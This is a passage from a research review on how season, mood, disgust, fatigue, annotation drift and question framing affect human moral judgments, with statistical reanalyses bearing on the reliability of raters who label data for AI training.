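| 10% | 12% | 8% |

The shift is largest, at nine percentage points, where people are evenly split. It is smaller for cases on which most people agree.

The two coefficients also reveal how much else changes from week to week. If n people answer in a week, and w is the variance from everything besides the season that moves a whole week's average, then:

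share of variation in weekly means due to the season ≈ 0.0064 / (0.0064 + w + 1/n)

In the eight replication years, the median week had 338 answers. If season and chance were the only influences, so that w was zero, the season would explain about 68% of the variation among weeks of that size. It explains only 14%, which implies that w is about 0.035, more than five times the seasonal variance. This estimate is rough and probably somewhat too high, because a few weeks had very few answers and chance affected them more. Even so, something other than season and chance moved the weekly averages a lot. It could have been news events or changes in who visited the website.

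### Who answers in which month

People found the website on their own and chose when to answer, and most of them presumably answered once. If the September visitors tend to be more traditional than the July visitors every year, the averages will show a seasonal cycle even if nobody's values change. The mix of visitors might change because, for example, lecturers send their students to the site at the start of each term. In 2017 and 2018, the number of answers per week ranged from 245 to 3,879, so visitors arrive in bursts.

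Hohm and colleagues tested this explanation with 24,199 further questionnaires from August 2021 to August 2022, which also recorded politics, gender, age, income and religiosity. The mix of visitors changed over the year, with women more common in spring and older and wealthier people more common in summer and winter. The researchers predicted each person's score from the five characteristics, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and averaged the differences.

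This adjustment raised the coefficient for the binding values from 0.21 to 0.35 and lowered the p-value from 0.14 to 0.01. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no cycle.) So the changing mix of visitors, at least on these five characteristics, seems to have hidden part of the cycle instead of creating it.

Politics alone is also an unlikely explanation. Given the gaps that Vartanova and colleagues found, conservatives' share of visitors would have to be at least 30 percentage points higher in September than in June to produce the full swing. Hohm and colleagues found only a weak seasonal pattern in visitors' politics. But the test covers a single year, and the adjustment can't remove differences that the questionnaire didn't record, such as why someone came to the site.

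*Seasonality of mood and affect in a large general population sample* (Winthorst, Bos and colleagues, 2020) reports an open online survey in the Netherlands in which people who answered in spring were in slightly better moods than people who answered in other seasons. Two-thirds of the participants answered in spring, largely because a national newspaper ran an article about the project one April. The spring participants were older, better paid and more often male. The seasonal effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but it disappeared when they looked at 503 people who had answered twice, in different seasons.

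Winthorst and colleagues had calculated the sample they needed to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a small one in the smaller group. They also measured mood, not moral values. Still, their results suggest that a seasonal difference between people can remain after adjustment for age, sex and income but not appear when the same people answer again.

Hohm and colleagues call for studies that follow the same people across the seasons. The closest existing studies weren't designed for this. Vartanova and colleagues gave 237 Americans the same moral questions before and after the arrival of Covid-19 and found no systematic change. The 73 people who took the full questionnaire answered in mid-September and mid-March, close to the two predicted peaks, so the seasonal cycle would produce almost no change in their answers. Most of the others answered in February and again around the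 end of April, and between those dates the cycle would produce a rise of only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. According to FiloLab's notice *Ivar Rodríguez Hannikainen*, Hannikainen and colleagues studied changes in empathy and morality over 15 weeks to find out whether people who want to become more empathic succeed.

### Anxiety, weather and holidays

Hohm and colleagues suspected that anxiety might explain the cycle, because earlier research had linked a sense of threat to stronger support for binding values. They used 90,431 anxiety questionnaires from another website and ten years of Google searches for "anxiety" and "anxious". Both measures peaked and dipped at roughly the same times as support for binding values.

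The researchers then estimated how much anxiety explained the link between the wave and the binding values. Accounting for anxiety reduced the wave's coefficient by about a tenth in the questionnaire data (from 0.47 to 0.43) and by about a fifth in the search data (from 0.38 to 0.30). Most of the cycle therefore remained unexplained. Depression and stress, which the researchers measured with additional data, did not predict the binding values in the same way.

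Two things that both peak in spring and autumn will tend to move together whether or not one causes the other. Simone Schnall, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the work, told Nautilus that the results are correlations and that people shouldn't conclude that the weather changes morality. Vartanova and colleagues' results also count somewhat against the anxiety explanation, because support for binding values did not clearly rise when the pandemic began, even among the people who felt most threatened by it. Experiments that change people's moods are a better test of whether anxiety affects moral judgment.

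If anxiety does play a part, something must make it seasonal. In *Seasonal change can affect people's moods*, Hohm and Schaller suggest that pleasant weather lowers anxiety in summer and holidays lower it in midwinter. They point out that the summer dip in binding values was larger in US counties where temperature varied more over the year, but the winter dip was not.

### Other countries and a second set of values

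The evidence from other countries is mixed. Hohm and colleagues combined ten years of answers from each of three countries into a single calendar year and fitted a free wave. Among 19,377 respondents in Canada, they found two clear peaks a few weeks later than in the United States. Among 16,825 in the United Kingdom, they found one dip in summer and none in winter. They have no firm explanation for the British pattern, though they suggest winter customs might differ.

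In Australia, with 8,595 respondents, the researchers found two weaker peaks, a few weeks earlier than the American ones. Australian seasons are the reverse of American ones, but a wave with two evenly spaced peaks looks the same after a shift of six months. The timing therefore can't show whether the peaks follow the weather or the calendar. However, the explanation based on pleasant weather and holidays predicts one large dip in December for Australia, where Christmas falls in summer, and gives little reason for another in June.

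The Australian cycle may not be real, though. Its coefficient was 0.29 and its reported p-value was 0.03, but the test assumes that the researchers chose the wave in advance, when they actually fitted it to the data. Correcting for even two fitted parameters would raise the p-value to about 0.12. The same correction makes little difference for Canada and the United Kingdom, where the coefficients were about 0.6.

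Ivory Toldson, a psychologist at Howard University, cautions in Scientific American's *Moral Judgments May Shift with the Seasons* that the respondents came from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that other people's moral experience may differ. AI companies recruit raters in many countries, including some near the equator where the length of the day hardly changes, so a seasonal pattern found in Americans would be a poor guide to their answers.

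In November 2026, two of the original researchers and a new colleague published a follow-up, *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026). They used a survey covering ten values, in which 31,981 Americans had rated how important things such as politeness, wealth and respect for tradition were to them. The researchers predicted that conformity, tradition and security would follow the same cycle as the binding values, because all three emphasize stability.

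Conformity peaked at about the expected times, in February and March and again in August and September. The results for tradition and security were less robust, and Bazaz and colleagues call the outcome a partial replication. They also found cycles in achievement, power and benevolence, which they had not predicted. Anxiety, as measured by Google searches, did not clearly predict any of the ten values.

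The replication is weaker than its reported p-values suggest. Bazaz and colleagues used the same kind of test as for Australia, which does not allow for the fitted wave's four free coefficients. The wave for conformity explained 17% of the variation in 52 weekly means, but a wave with four free coefficients would explain about 8% of pure noise. Allowing for those coefficients raises the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.06 for conformity and from 0.008 to about 0.15 for benevolence. Each cycle survived the removal of any single year, but this check guards only against one unusual year. The dates of the conformity peaks add a little support, although two evenly spaced peaks would fall within a month of the predicted dates by chance about a third of the time.

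The follow-up also used volunteers from YourMorals, so it shares the original study's main weakness. Bazaz and colleagues acknowledge that people with certain values may have been more likely to take the survey at certain times of year, and they lacked the data to adjust for this. The best evidence for a seasonal cycle is still the test of the fixed wave on eight years of new American data.

### From general values to particular cases

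None of these studies asked people to judge a particular request or a chatbot's answer. Someone may value respect for authority more in March than in June and still give the same verdict in both months on whether a chatbot should help an employee deceive a manager. Hohm and colleagues suggest that court decisions, prejudice and the results of close elections might vary with the season, but they didn't test any of these.

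Most harm ratings for AI training probably draw more on care and fairness than on the binding values. Raters use care and fairness when they judge whether a request could injure or cheat someone, and Hohm and colleagues found no consistent seasonal cycle in either value. The season is more likely to affect ratings of items such as a joke about a religion, an insult to a national flag, sexual content, or advice on defying a parent.

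Even for those items, the nine-point swing is probably too high. It assumes that the verdict on a case moves as much as the value behind it, but many other things also affect the verdict. Suppose that people's scores on authority have a correlation of 0.3 with their verdicts on a case about defying a parent, and that the season affects the verdict only through that value. The verdicts would then move by 0.3 × 0.113, or about 0.03 standard deviations, either side of their average. On an evenly divided case, 51.4% of raters would object at the peak and 48.6% at the trough. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found far more reversals from one week to the next, but many cancelled out, whereas hiring more raters in the same month would not remove a seasonal difference of three points.

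## Mood, disgust and fatigue in the person judging

Researchers have used hypnosis, foul smells and bitter drinks to put people in a bad mood and see whether their moral ratings change. These experiments are a more direct test of whether feelings alter moral judgment than the link between seasonal anxiety and moral values, because researchers can't assign people to a season.

A *state effect* occurs when a rater's passing condition, unrelated to the item, changes the rating. For example, a rater might score a request more harshly after a bad night's sleep. Disgust at the request itself is not a state effect, because it is a response to the item. Psychologists call a feeling *incidental* when it comes from something other than the item being judged.

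Lasting differences between people don't count as instability either. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled results from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted in general tend to make harsher moral judgments, with a correlation of 0.23. That tendency is a stable part of how a rater judges.

The effects of mood, disgust and fatigue are occasion noise if each rater's condition varies independently, but they shift many raters' judgments together if those raters are in the same condition at once, as at the end of a working day.

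### Hypnosis, a bad smell and a comedy clip

The earliest published experiment on incidental disgust used hypnosis. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) told hypnotized people that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word ("take" for some, "often" for others). The participants then rated stories, including one about a politician who accepts bribes and one about a man who eats his dead dog. Half of the stories contained the participant's trigger word, and people rated the same behavior as more wrong when the word was present.

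The design is clever because each person serves as their own comparison and the trigger word has nothing to do with the story. The evidence is weaker, with only 45 people in the first experiment and 63 in the second. The difference in the second was significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores results in the unpredicted direction. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The second experiment also included an innocent character, Dan, who picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. Some people who read their trigger word in his story condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something."

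Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) tested more ordinary sources of disgust in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*. In their first experiment, 127 people rated transgressions while exposed to no added smell or to a weaker or stronger dose of a novelty "fart spray". Those who smelled the spray gave harsher ratings. In three other experiments, people worked at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting memory, or watched the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. These made ratings harsher only among people who said they usually pay attention to bodily sensations.

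A finding that holds for only part of a sample needs more caution, since researchers who can look at several subgroups have several chances of finding something. Schnall and colleagues also mention a pilot study in which people put an arm into a disgusting goo and their ratings did not change. They suggest that participants discounted the disgust because its source was too obvious. This could be true, but if disgust can fail to affect ratings for that reason, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

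Amusement seemed to have the opposite effect. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, showed 79 people five minutes of either television comedy or a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked them to judge the dilemma about pushing a large man off a footbridge. Ten of the 41 people who watched the comedy found pushing him acceptable, compared with 3 of the 38 who watched the documentary. The odds were nearly four times as high after the comedy, but the difference would not have been significant on a standard chi-squared test if one fewer person in the comedy group had approved. The clip made no clear difference to judgments of a second dilemma, in which flipping a switch would save several people at the cost of one.

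Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer (2011) later found, in *Divergent Effects of Different Positive Emotions on Moral Judgment*, that comedy made people more permissive while uplifting stories made them less so. If that is right, knowing that someone is in a good mood is not enough to predict which way their ratings will move.

### The results of larger studies

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined all the experiments they could find on this question, including 20 unpublished ones. Across 50 experiments with about 5,100 people in total, disgust made the average judgment harsher by 0.11 standard deviations of individual ratings (Cohen's *d*). The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones.

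One would expect this gap if journals or researchers tended to set aside experiments that found nothing. Landy and Goodwin looked for missing experiments by plotting each published effect against its precision. The results of small experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the average, because chance pushes them up as often as down. In the plot, too many of the small experiments had large positive effects.

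They then used *trim and fill*, which estimates how many results are missing from the thin side of the plot, adds mirror images of the extreme results from the other side, and recalculates the average. The method added ten results, and the effect fell to −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. Trim and fill is a rough method, since a plot can be lopsided for reasons other than missing results, such as small experiments using stronger smells. But Landy and Goodwin think even the original average of 0.11 is an upper bound, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated the effect.

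Disgusting tastes and smells were a possible exception, since they had produced larger effects than pictures or memories. The most striking result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), who gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged the characters in six stories more harshly, by 1.09 standard deviations compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch.

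With groups that small, any significant result had to be large. The comparison with water involved 15 people who drank bitters and 21 who drank water. The standard error of *d* is about √(1/15 + 1/21), or 0.34, so only an observed difference of roughly 0.7 or more would be significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect were 0.1, a result could be significant only if it overestimated the effect about sevenfold.

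Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies, using the same six stories. Participants found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 out of 7 on average. Their average wrongness scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The reported test statistics imply an effect of about 0.10 compared with water (margin of error 0.16) and about −0.05 compared with punch (margin of error 0.14).

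A more detailed analysis of the individual ratings did find significantly harsher judgments after bitters than after water. Disgust is an unlikely reason, since fruit punch had at least as large an effect. People who drank bitters or punch were also more likely to guess at least part of what the experiment was about (61% and 52%, against 39% for water), although the difference from water was clear only for bitters.

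In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, Donnellan and colleagues tested 1,412 people across two studies and also found no direct effect of disgust. They found no sign that the effect depended on how closely people attend to their bodies, as it had in three of the 2008 experiments. With 1,412 people split into two equal groups, the margin of error is only about 0.10 standard deviations. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two experiments, with 87 and 510 people, that found evidence against the idea that disgust makes people condemn harmless behavior, as it had seemed to do in the case of Dan.

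### A review that disagrees

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) is the main dissent. It pooled 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40. Forty of those studies measured a trait, how easily people are disgusted in general. The other 61 dealt with passing disgust, and their average effect was 0.30, still almost three times Landy and Goodwin's figure. The paper found little evidence of publication bias.

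Salvo and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work and counted a wider range of outcomes as moral, such as attitudes to other social groups, political orientation, trust and guilt. When a study measured several kinds of moral judgment, they chose one on theoretical grounds. They also left out the large studies by Ghelfi's and Donnellan's teams, although their search ran until October 2021. This omission can't explain the whole disagreement, because when results differ this much, the usual method gives large and small studies similar weight. A few more results near zero would therefore lower the average only a little.

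The average also combines very different effects. The effect was 0.41 in 17 studies that used tastes, smells, sounds or images, but 0.05 for dirty surroundings and 0.00 for tasks involving washing or cleanliness. In the eight studies that are probably most like a rater's situation, people judged somebody else while feeling disgust that wasn't aimed at anyone, and the average effect was −0.03. Eight studies are few, but they give no reason to expect a rater's passing disgust to matter much.

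| Evidence on induced disgust | People | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Eskine and colleagues, bitters against water | 36 | 1.09 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitters against water | about 750 | 0.10 (calculated) |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitters against punch | about 770 | −0.05 (calculated) |
| Landy and Goodwin, all experiments | about 5,100 | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin, corrected for missing results | | −0.01 |
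| Salvo and colleagues, passing disgust | 7,032 | 0.30 |

The average effect of induced disgust is therefore probably between zero and about 0.1 standard deviations. The large experiments deserve the most weight because their researchers fixed the method in advance or used samples big enough to measure a small effect. Their results agree with the corrected average.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would raise a score by about 1.4 points on Ghelfi and colleagues' scale, where the standard deviation was about 14. On a yes-or-no item that divides people evenly, it would raise the share of disgusted raters who object from 50% to 54%. Few raters feel as disgusted on an ordinary working day as someone who has just swallowed the bitters. If one in twenty did, the average score for the whole group would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

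Disgust could have large effects on individuals even if the average effect is near zero, by making some people harsher and others more lenient. Scores would then be more spread out in the bitters group than in the water group. There is no sign of this in the standard deviations that Ghelfi and colleagues report for each study, which combine to 13.6 for bitters and 14.0 for water. If half of the people given bitters had moved up by seven points and half down by seven, regardless of how harsh they were initially, the standard deviation for bitters would have been almost 16. Smaller shifts in both directions could have gone unnoticed.

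Disgust may also be the wrong feeling to study. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offenses while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water were the harshest. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review, describes research in which fear, anger, grief and disgust all made the most emotionally sensitive people condemn more, apparently because all four are arousing. Pain and anger are more common at work than foul smells, but neither their effects nor the amusement result has been tested in the kind of large replications that shrank the effect of disgust. The hypothesis that strained raters could bias reward models is also about months of reading distressing material, and we can't infer much about that from a few minutes of any feeling.

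### Judges before a meal break

The best-known evidence on fatigue comes from courts. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges out, so they choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. They did not measure the judges' mood or tiredness, and they could not tell whether food or rest caused the recovery.

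If the temporary state of the person judging caused the fall from 65% to 5%, it would have to shift judgments by about two standard deviations, assuming the same bell curve and threshold as in the seasonal calculation. That is about twenty times the largest credible effect of disgust.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) argued in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* that the cases were not heard in random order. People who worked in the system told them that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within each group. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Representation alone could hardly explain the pattern, because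 even if every early case had a lawyer and every late case had none, those averages would produce a fall from about 35% to 15%, which is much smaller than the one in the data. Danziger and colleagues' answer doesn't deal with everything else that might vary with a case's place in the queue.

Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*. Favorable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones. A judge who has six minutes left before lunch and doesn't want to run over might hear the next case if it looks like a quick refusal, but leave it until after lunch if it looks like a likely release. The last case before lunch would then usually be a refusal and the first one after lunch would often be a release, even if the judge never got tired.

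Glöckner simulated judges who planned ahead in this way and found a decline similar in size to the real one. He also showed that some decline can appear without any planning. A session of fixed length has room for more cases when the rulings are short, and short rulings are mostly refusals. So the sessions that reach a twelfth case tend to contain many refusals.

The simulation shows that the data would look much the same whether or not tiredness affected the judges, so the size of the decline can't be used to estimate the effect of fatigue. Later evidence on hunger points in the other direction. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, used about half a million cases and found that fasting judges were more lenient. This may be because fasting for Ramadan involves religious reflection as well as hunger.

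The evidence that self-control runs down with use is also weak. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. A tiring task reduced performance on the next task by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The tiring task lasted only minutes, so the result may not apply to raters who work for hours.

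The dispute over the judges also applies to rating work. If raters choose when to take a break, or if a platform shows easy items first, scores will change over a session for reasons other than tiredness. Showing the items in random order removes the effect of item order. Dealing with self-chosen breaks requires scheduling them at fixed times, or at least an analysis that doesn't treat the last item before a break as a random one.

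### Sleep and the time of day

In small experiments, sleep loss has affected how quickly people answer moral dilemmas more clearly than what they answer. *The Effects of 53 Hours of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgment* (Killgore et al., 2007) reports that 26 military personnel took longer over emotionally difficult dilemmas after more than two days awake. Participants with higher emotional intelligence scores changed their verdicts less, but a subgroup difference in a sample of 26 is only weak evidence. Experiments that tire, hurry or distract people before sacrificial dilemmas have not consistently made them more or less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

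Reanalysis did not support a study that linked lost sleep to harsher sentences from judges. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) reported in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* that American federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have usually lost some sleep. Spamann (2018) reanalyzed the data in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* and found that the result depended on how the researchers had selected and transformed the sentencing data. The effect disappeared with better methods, and it did not appear in the sentences from 2004 to 2016 either.

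Research on time of day is mostly about behavior. In *The Morning Morality Effect*, Kouchaki and Smith (2014) found that people given chances to earn more by lying or cheating did so more often in the afternoon than in the morning. But in *The Morality of Larks and Owls*, Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) found that morning people behaved worse late at night and evening people behaved worse in the morning, so the effect may depend on whether someone is working at a bad time for them.

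People who cheat more when tired may still judge cheating just as harshly, so these experiments give no reason to expect harsher or milder harm ratings in the afternoon. They do suggest that tired raters may skim more, since skimming is a small form of cheating and raters paid per item gain from it. Skimming would make ratings more erratic, but it wouldn't make them harsher or milder overall unless the raters who skim all favor the same default answer.

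### Ten weeks of labeling tweets

Laboratory experiments last an hour at most, whereas rating projects can last months. Two studies from 2026 followed raters over several weeks. In one, people decided whether tweets were positive or negative, and in the other they identified persuasion techniques. Neither task involved moral ratings, so the studies can show how raters' work changes over a long project, but not how much moral ratings would change.

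In the first study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students each labeled the same 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students, all native speakers, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500, mostly between mid-March and late May.

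In the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, and more than half of the decline came between the fourth and fifth batches. Their version of kappa assumes that all five labels are equally likely by chance, which makes chance agreement 20%. A kappa of k therefore means that two raters agree on a share 0.2 + 0.8k of the tweets, so agreement fell from about 94% to 68%. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention but doesn't show the decline.

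Speed did not explain the drop in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up mostly early on, while agreement was still high. They spent no more or less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others. Agreement also did not depend much on a tweet's length or on whether software had confidently identified its language. But those are crude measures of difficulty, and neither would detect irony, which the researchers think made many tweets hard to classify.

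The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last of the three labels that a tweet received.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Agreement between two raters (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a context, or what this report calls a state, with similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. They recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or even label together in live sessions.

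The table doesn't fit that explanation well. Kappa drops most between the first two rows, even though a person's energy is much the same after half an hour as after one minute. It doesn't drop between the second and third rows, when energy has time to change.

Contact between the raters would explain the first row better. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people who label the same tweet within a minute are at most about seven tweets apart. People who start together but work at their own pace soon drift further apart. If one takes 15 seconds per tweet and another takes 17, they are more than three minutes apart after 100 tweets. Ordinary parallel work should therefore have left many tweets in the second row, but it has only 120, compared with 901 in the first. The students seem to have been kept in step, and they may have been sitting together and talking. They could have discussed their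 labels even though the software hid them from one another. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the labeling as independent, and the timestamps can't disprove that. If the students did confer, 0.98 measures how well they coordinated, and live sessions would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

The researchers also raise uneven workload as a possible explanation. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks. The fifth, where agreement dropped sharply, coincided with the end of a quarter, when students have more tests and deadlines. The seventh lasted a month and ran into exam preparation. Students with deadlines would have labeled in spare moments on different days, and they might also have paid less attention. The same pressure would then have caused both the long gaps and the lower agreement, and a 48-hour limit could make things worse by adding another deadline.

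The average gap also grew over the project, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, so anything else that changed over the ten weeks could produce the same pattern. For example, the students had discussed their disagreements during training, and their shared understanding of the rules may have faded. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the explanations, and assigning the gaps at random would be better.

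There is some direct evidence of declining attention. Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labeling on autopilot. But runs also get longer when someone uses one label more often. If a rater's labels come in random order, then:

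average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

In the finished dataset, about 42% of tweets were neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of about 1.6 identical labels. A rater who came to label 60% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive would have an average run of 1.9, even if they read every tweet carefully. Their line between neutral and negative would have drifted, which is where the students disagreed most.

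No student labeled the same tweet twice, so it's impossible to tell whose labeling changed. If one student's labeling drifted, agreement would fall in two of the three pairs, so one person having a difficult month in April could account for much of the decline.

### Raters who improve with practice

Raters' judgments don't always get worse over a long project. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied how 25 people's labeling changed during a project. The raters read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques they saw, such as flattery or a show of disappointment. Each rater labeled 30 dialogues in one week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

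On average, raters kept only 65% of the technique labels they had given the first time. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 before and 1,816 after), so raters dropped roughly a third and added about as many new ones. The vague label "liking" became 25% less common, while "labeling", which has a clearer definition, became 46% more common. Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with their earlier labels than teachers, parents and teenagers were.

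Raters also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more certain of their answers. Yet they found the work more demanding at the end and were less satisfied with their performance. Markiewicz and colleagues see this as a normal stage of learning, in which people begin to notice their mistakes. Being tired of the task could also explain these results.

Learning is a kind of drift rather than a state effect, because it doesn't wear off overnight, and a developer might welcome it. But we can't tell from the study how much of the change came from practice. After the first 30 dialogues, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. They didn't discuss specific texts, but the session could still have changed how people applied the definitions. There was also no comparison group that labeled the 30 dialogues twice without the work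 in between, so some of the change is probably the inconsistency that shows up in any retest.

Agreement between raters rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the increase was not significant. The best evidence for improvement comes from AI models. Markiewicz and colleagues gave a model up to 30 of the labeled dialogues as examples, then had it label dialogues from the middle of the project. With 30 examples, its labels overlapped with the raters' by 53.6% when the examples had the later labels and by 52.1% when they had the earlier ones. A smaller model trained on the labels gained less than one point.

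However, the test favored the second set of labels. The same 25 people labeled the first set before the question session, and the second set and the test dialogues after it. A model trained on the second set would therefore match the test better even if the raters had only settled into new habits. Checking whether they had become more accurate would require comparing both sets with labels from people outside the project.

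## Wording, order and the way the question is asked

Developers can't do much about a rater's mood, but they decide how to word a question, what to show before it and what kind of answer to ask for. Each of these choices can change people's moral judgments even when the facts of the case stay the same. Changes caused by wording or order are called *framing effects*, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence on disgust. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing research still looks solid, whereas priming research, which claimed that barely noticeable cues could sway people's judgments, has had major replication failures.

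### Lives saved or lives lost

The best-known example of a wording effect is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and picked one of two programs to fight it. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another group read about them in terms of deaths.

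| Wording | Certain option | Risky option | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people are saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| "Die" | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programs, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die.

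*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. When each group saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. Trim and fill, the correction Landy and Goodwin used for disgust, added 93 results and reduced the average to 0.22, with a margin of error of 0.06. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 would move the share saying yes from about 40% to 60%, and an effect of 0.22 would move it from about 46% to 54%.

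The average is a poor guide to any one question, because the effects varied far more between studies than chance would explain. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In the first version they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about saving people and 79% when it was about people dying. The figures for the others were 43% and 83%. Chance can't explain gaps of 40 points or more in samples this large, so 0.22 would seriously underestimate the effect in this problem.

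Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long over the disease problems, but the wording affected them just as much as the others. Philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects were no less affected.

### Which dilemma comes first

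Order effects occur when people judge a case differently depending on what they have just judged. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Their 2015 study repeated the test with three dilemmas. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. Push is the footbridge dilemma with a hiker as the victim, and Drop replaces the push with a trapdoor. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad).

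The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People therefore thought diverting the boxcar was slightly good if they hadn't yet considered a more violent rescue, and slightly bad if they had. Ratings for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

The rating for the mild case moved towards the harsh one when the harsh one came first, although one might expect the contrast to make the mild case seem milder. People seem to have noticed that the dilemmas were alike and tried to treat them alike. Only 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. It isn't clear that a rater would react in the same way to two unrelated requests in a row.

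Expertise made no clear difference here either. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two dilemmas equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, 42% and 52% did. The ethicists' larger shift could be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them. According to a guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research confirmed that order affects philosophers.

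One of the 2012 findings did not replicate. In that study, philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first were more likely to endorse the general principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect (62% against 46%). In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%. Order may therefore influence people's stated principles less than it influences their judgments of particular cases.

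### Choosing, rating and matching

Psychologists can ask people to choose between two options or to rate each one. In a third format, called *matching*, they leave out a number and ask people what it would have to be to make the options equally good.

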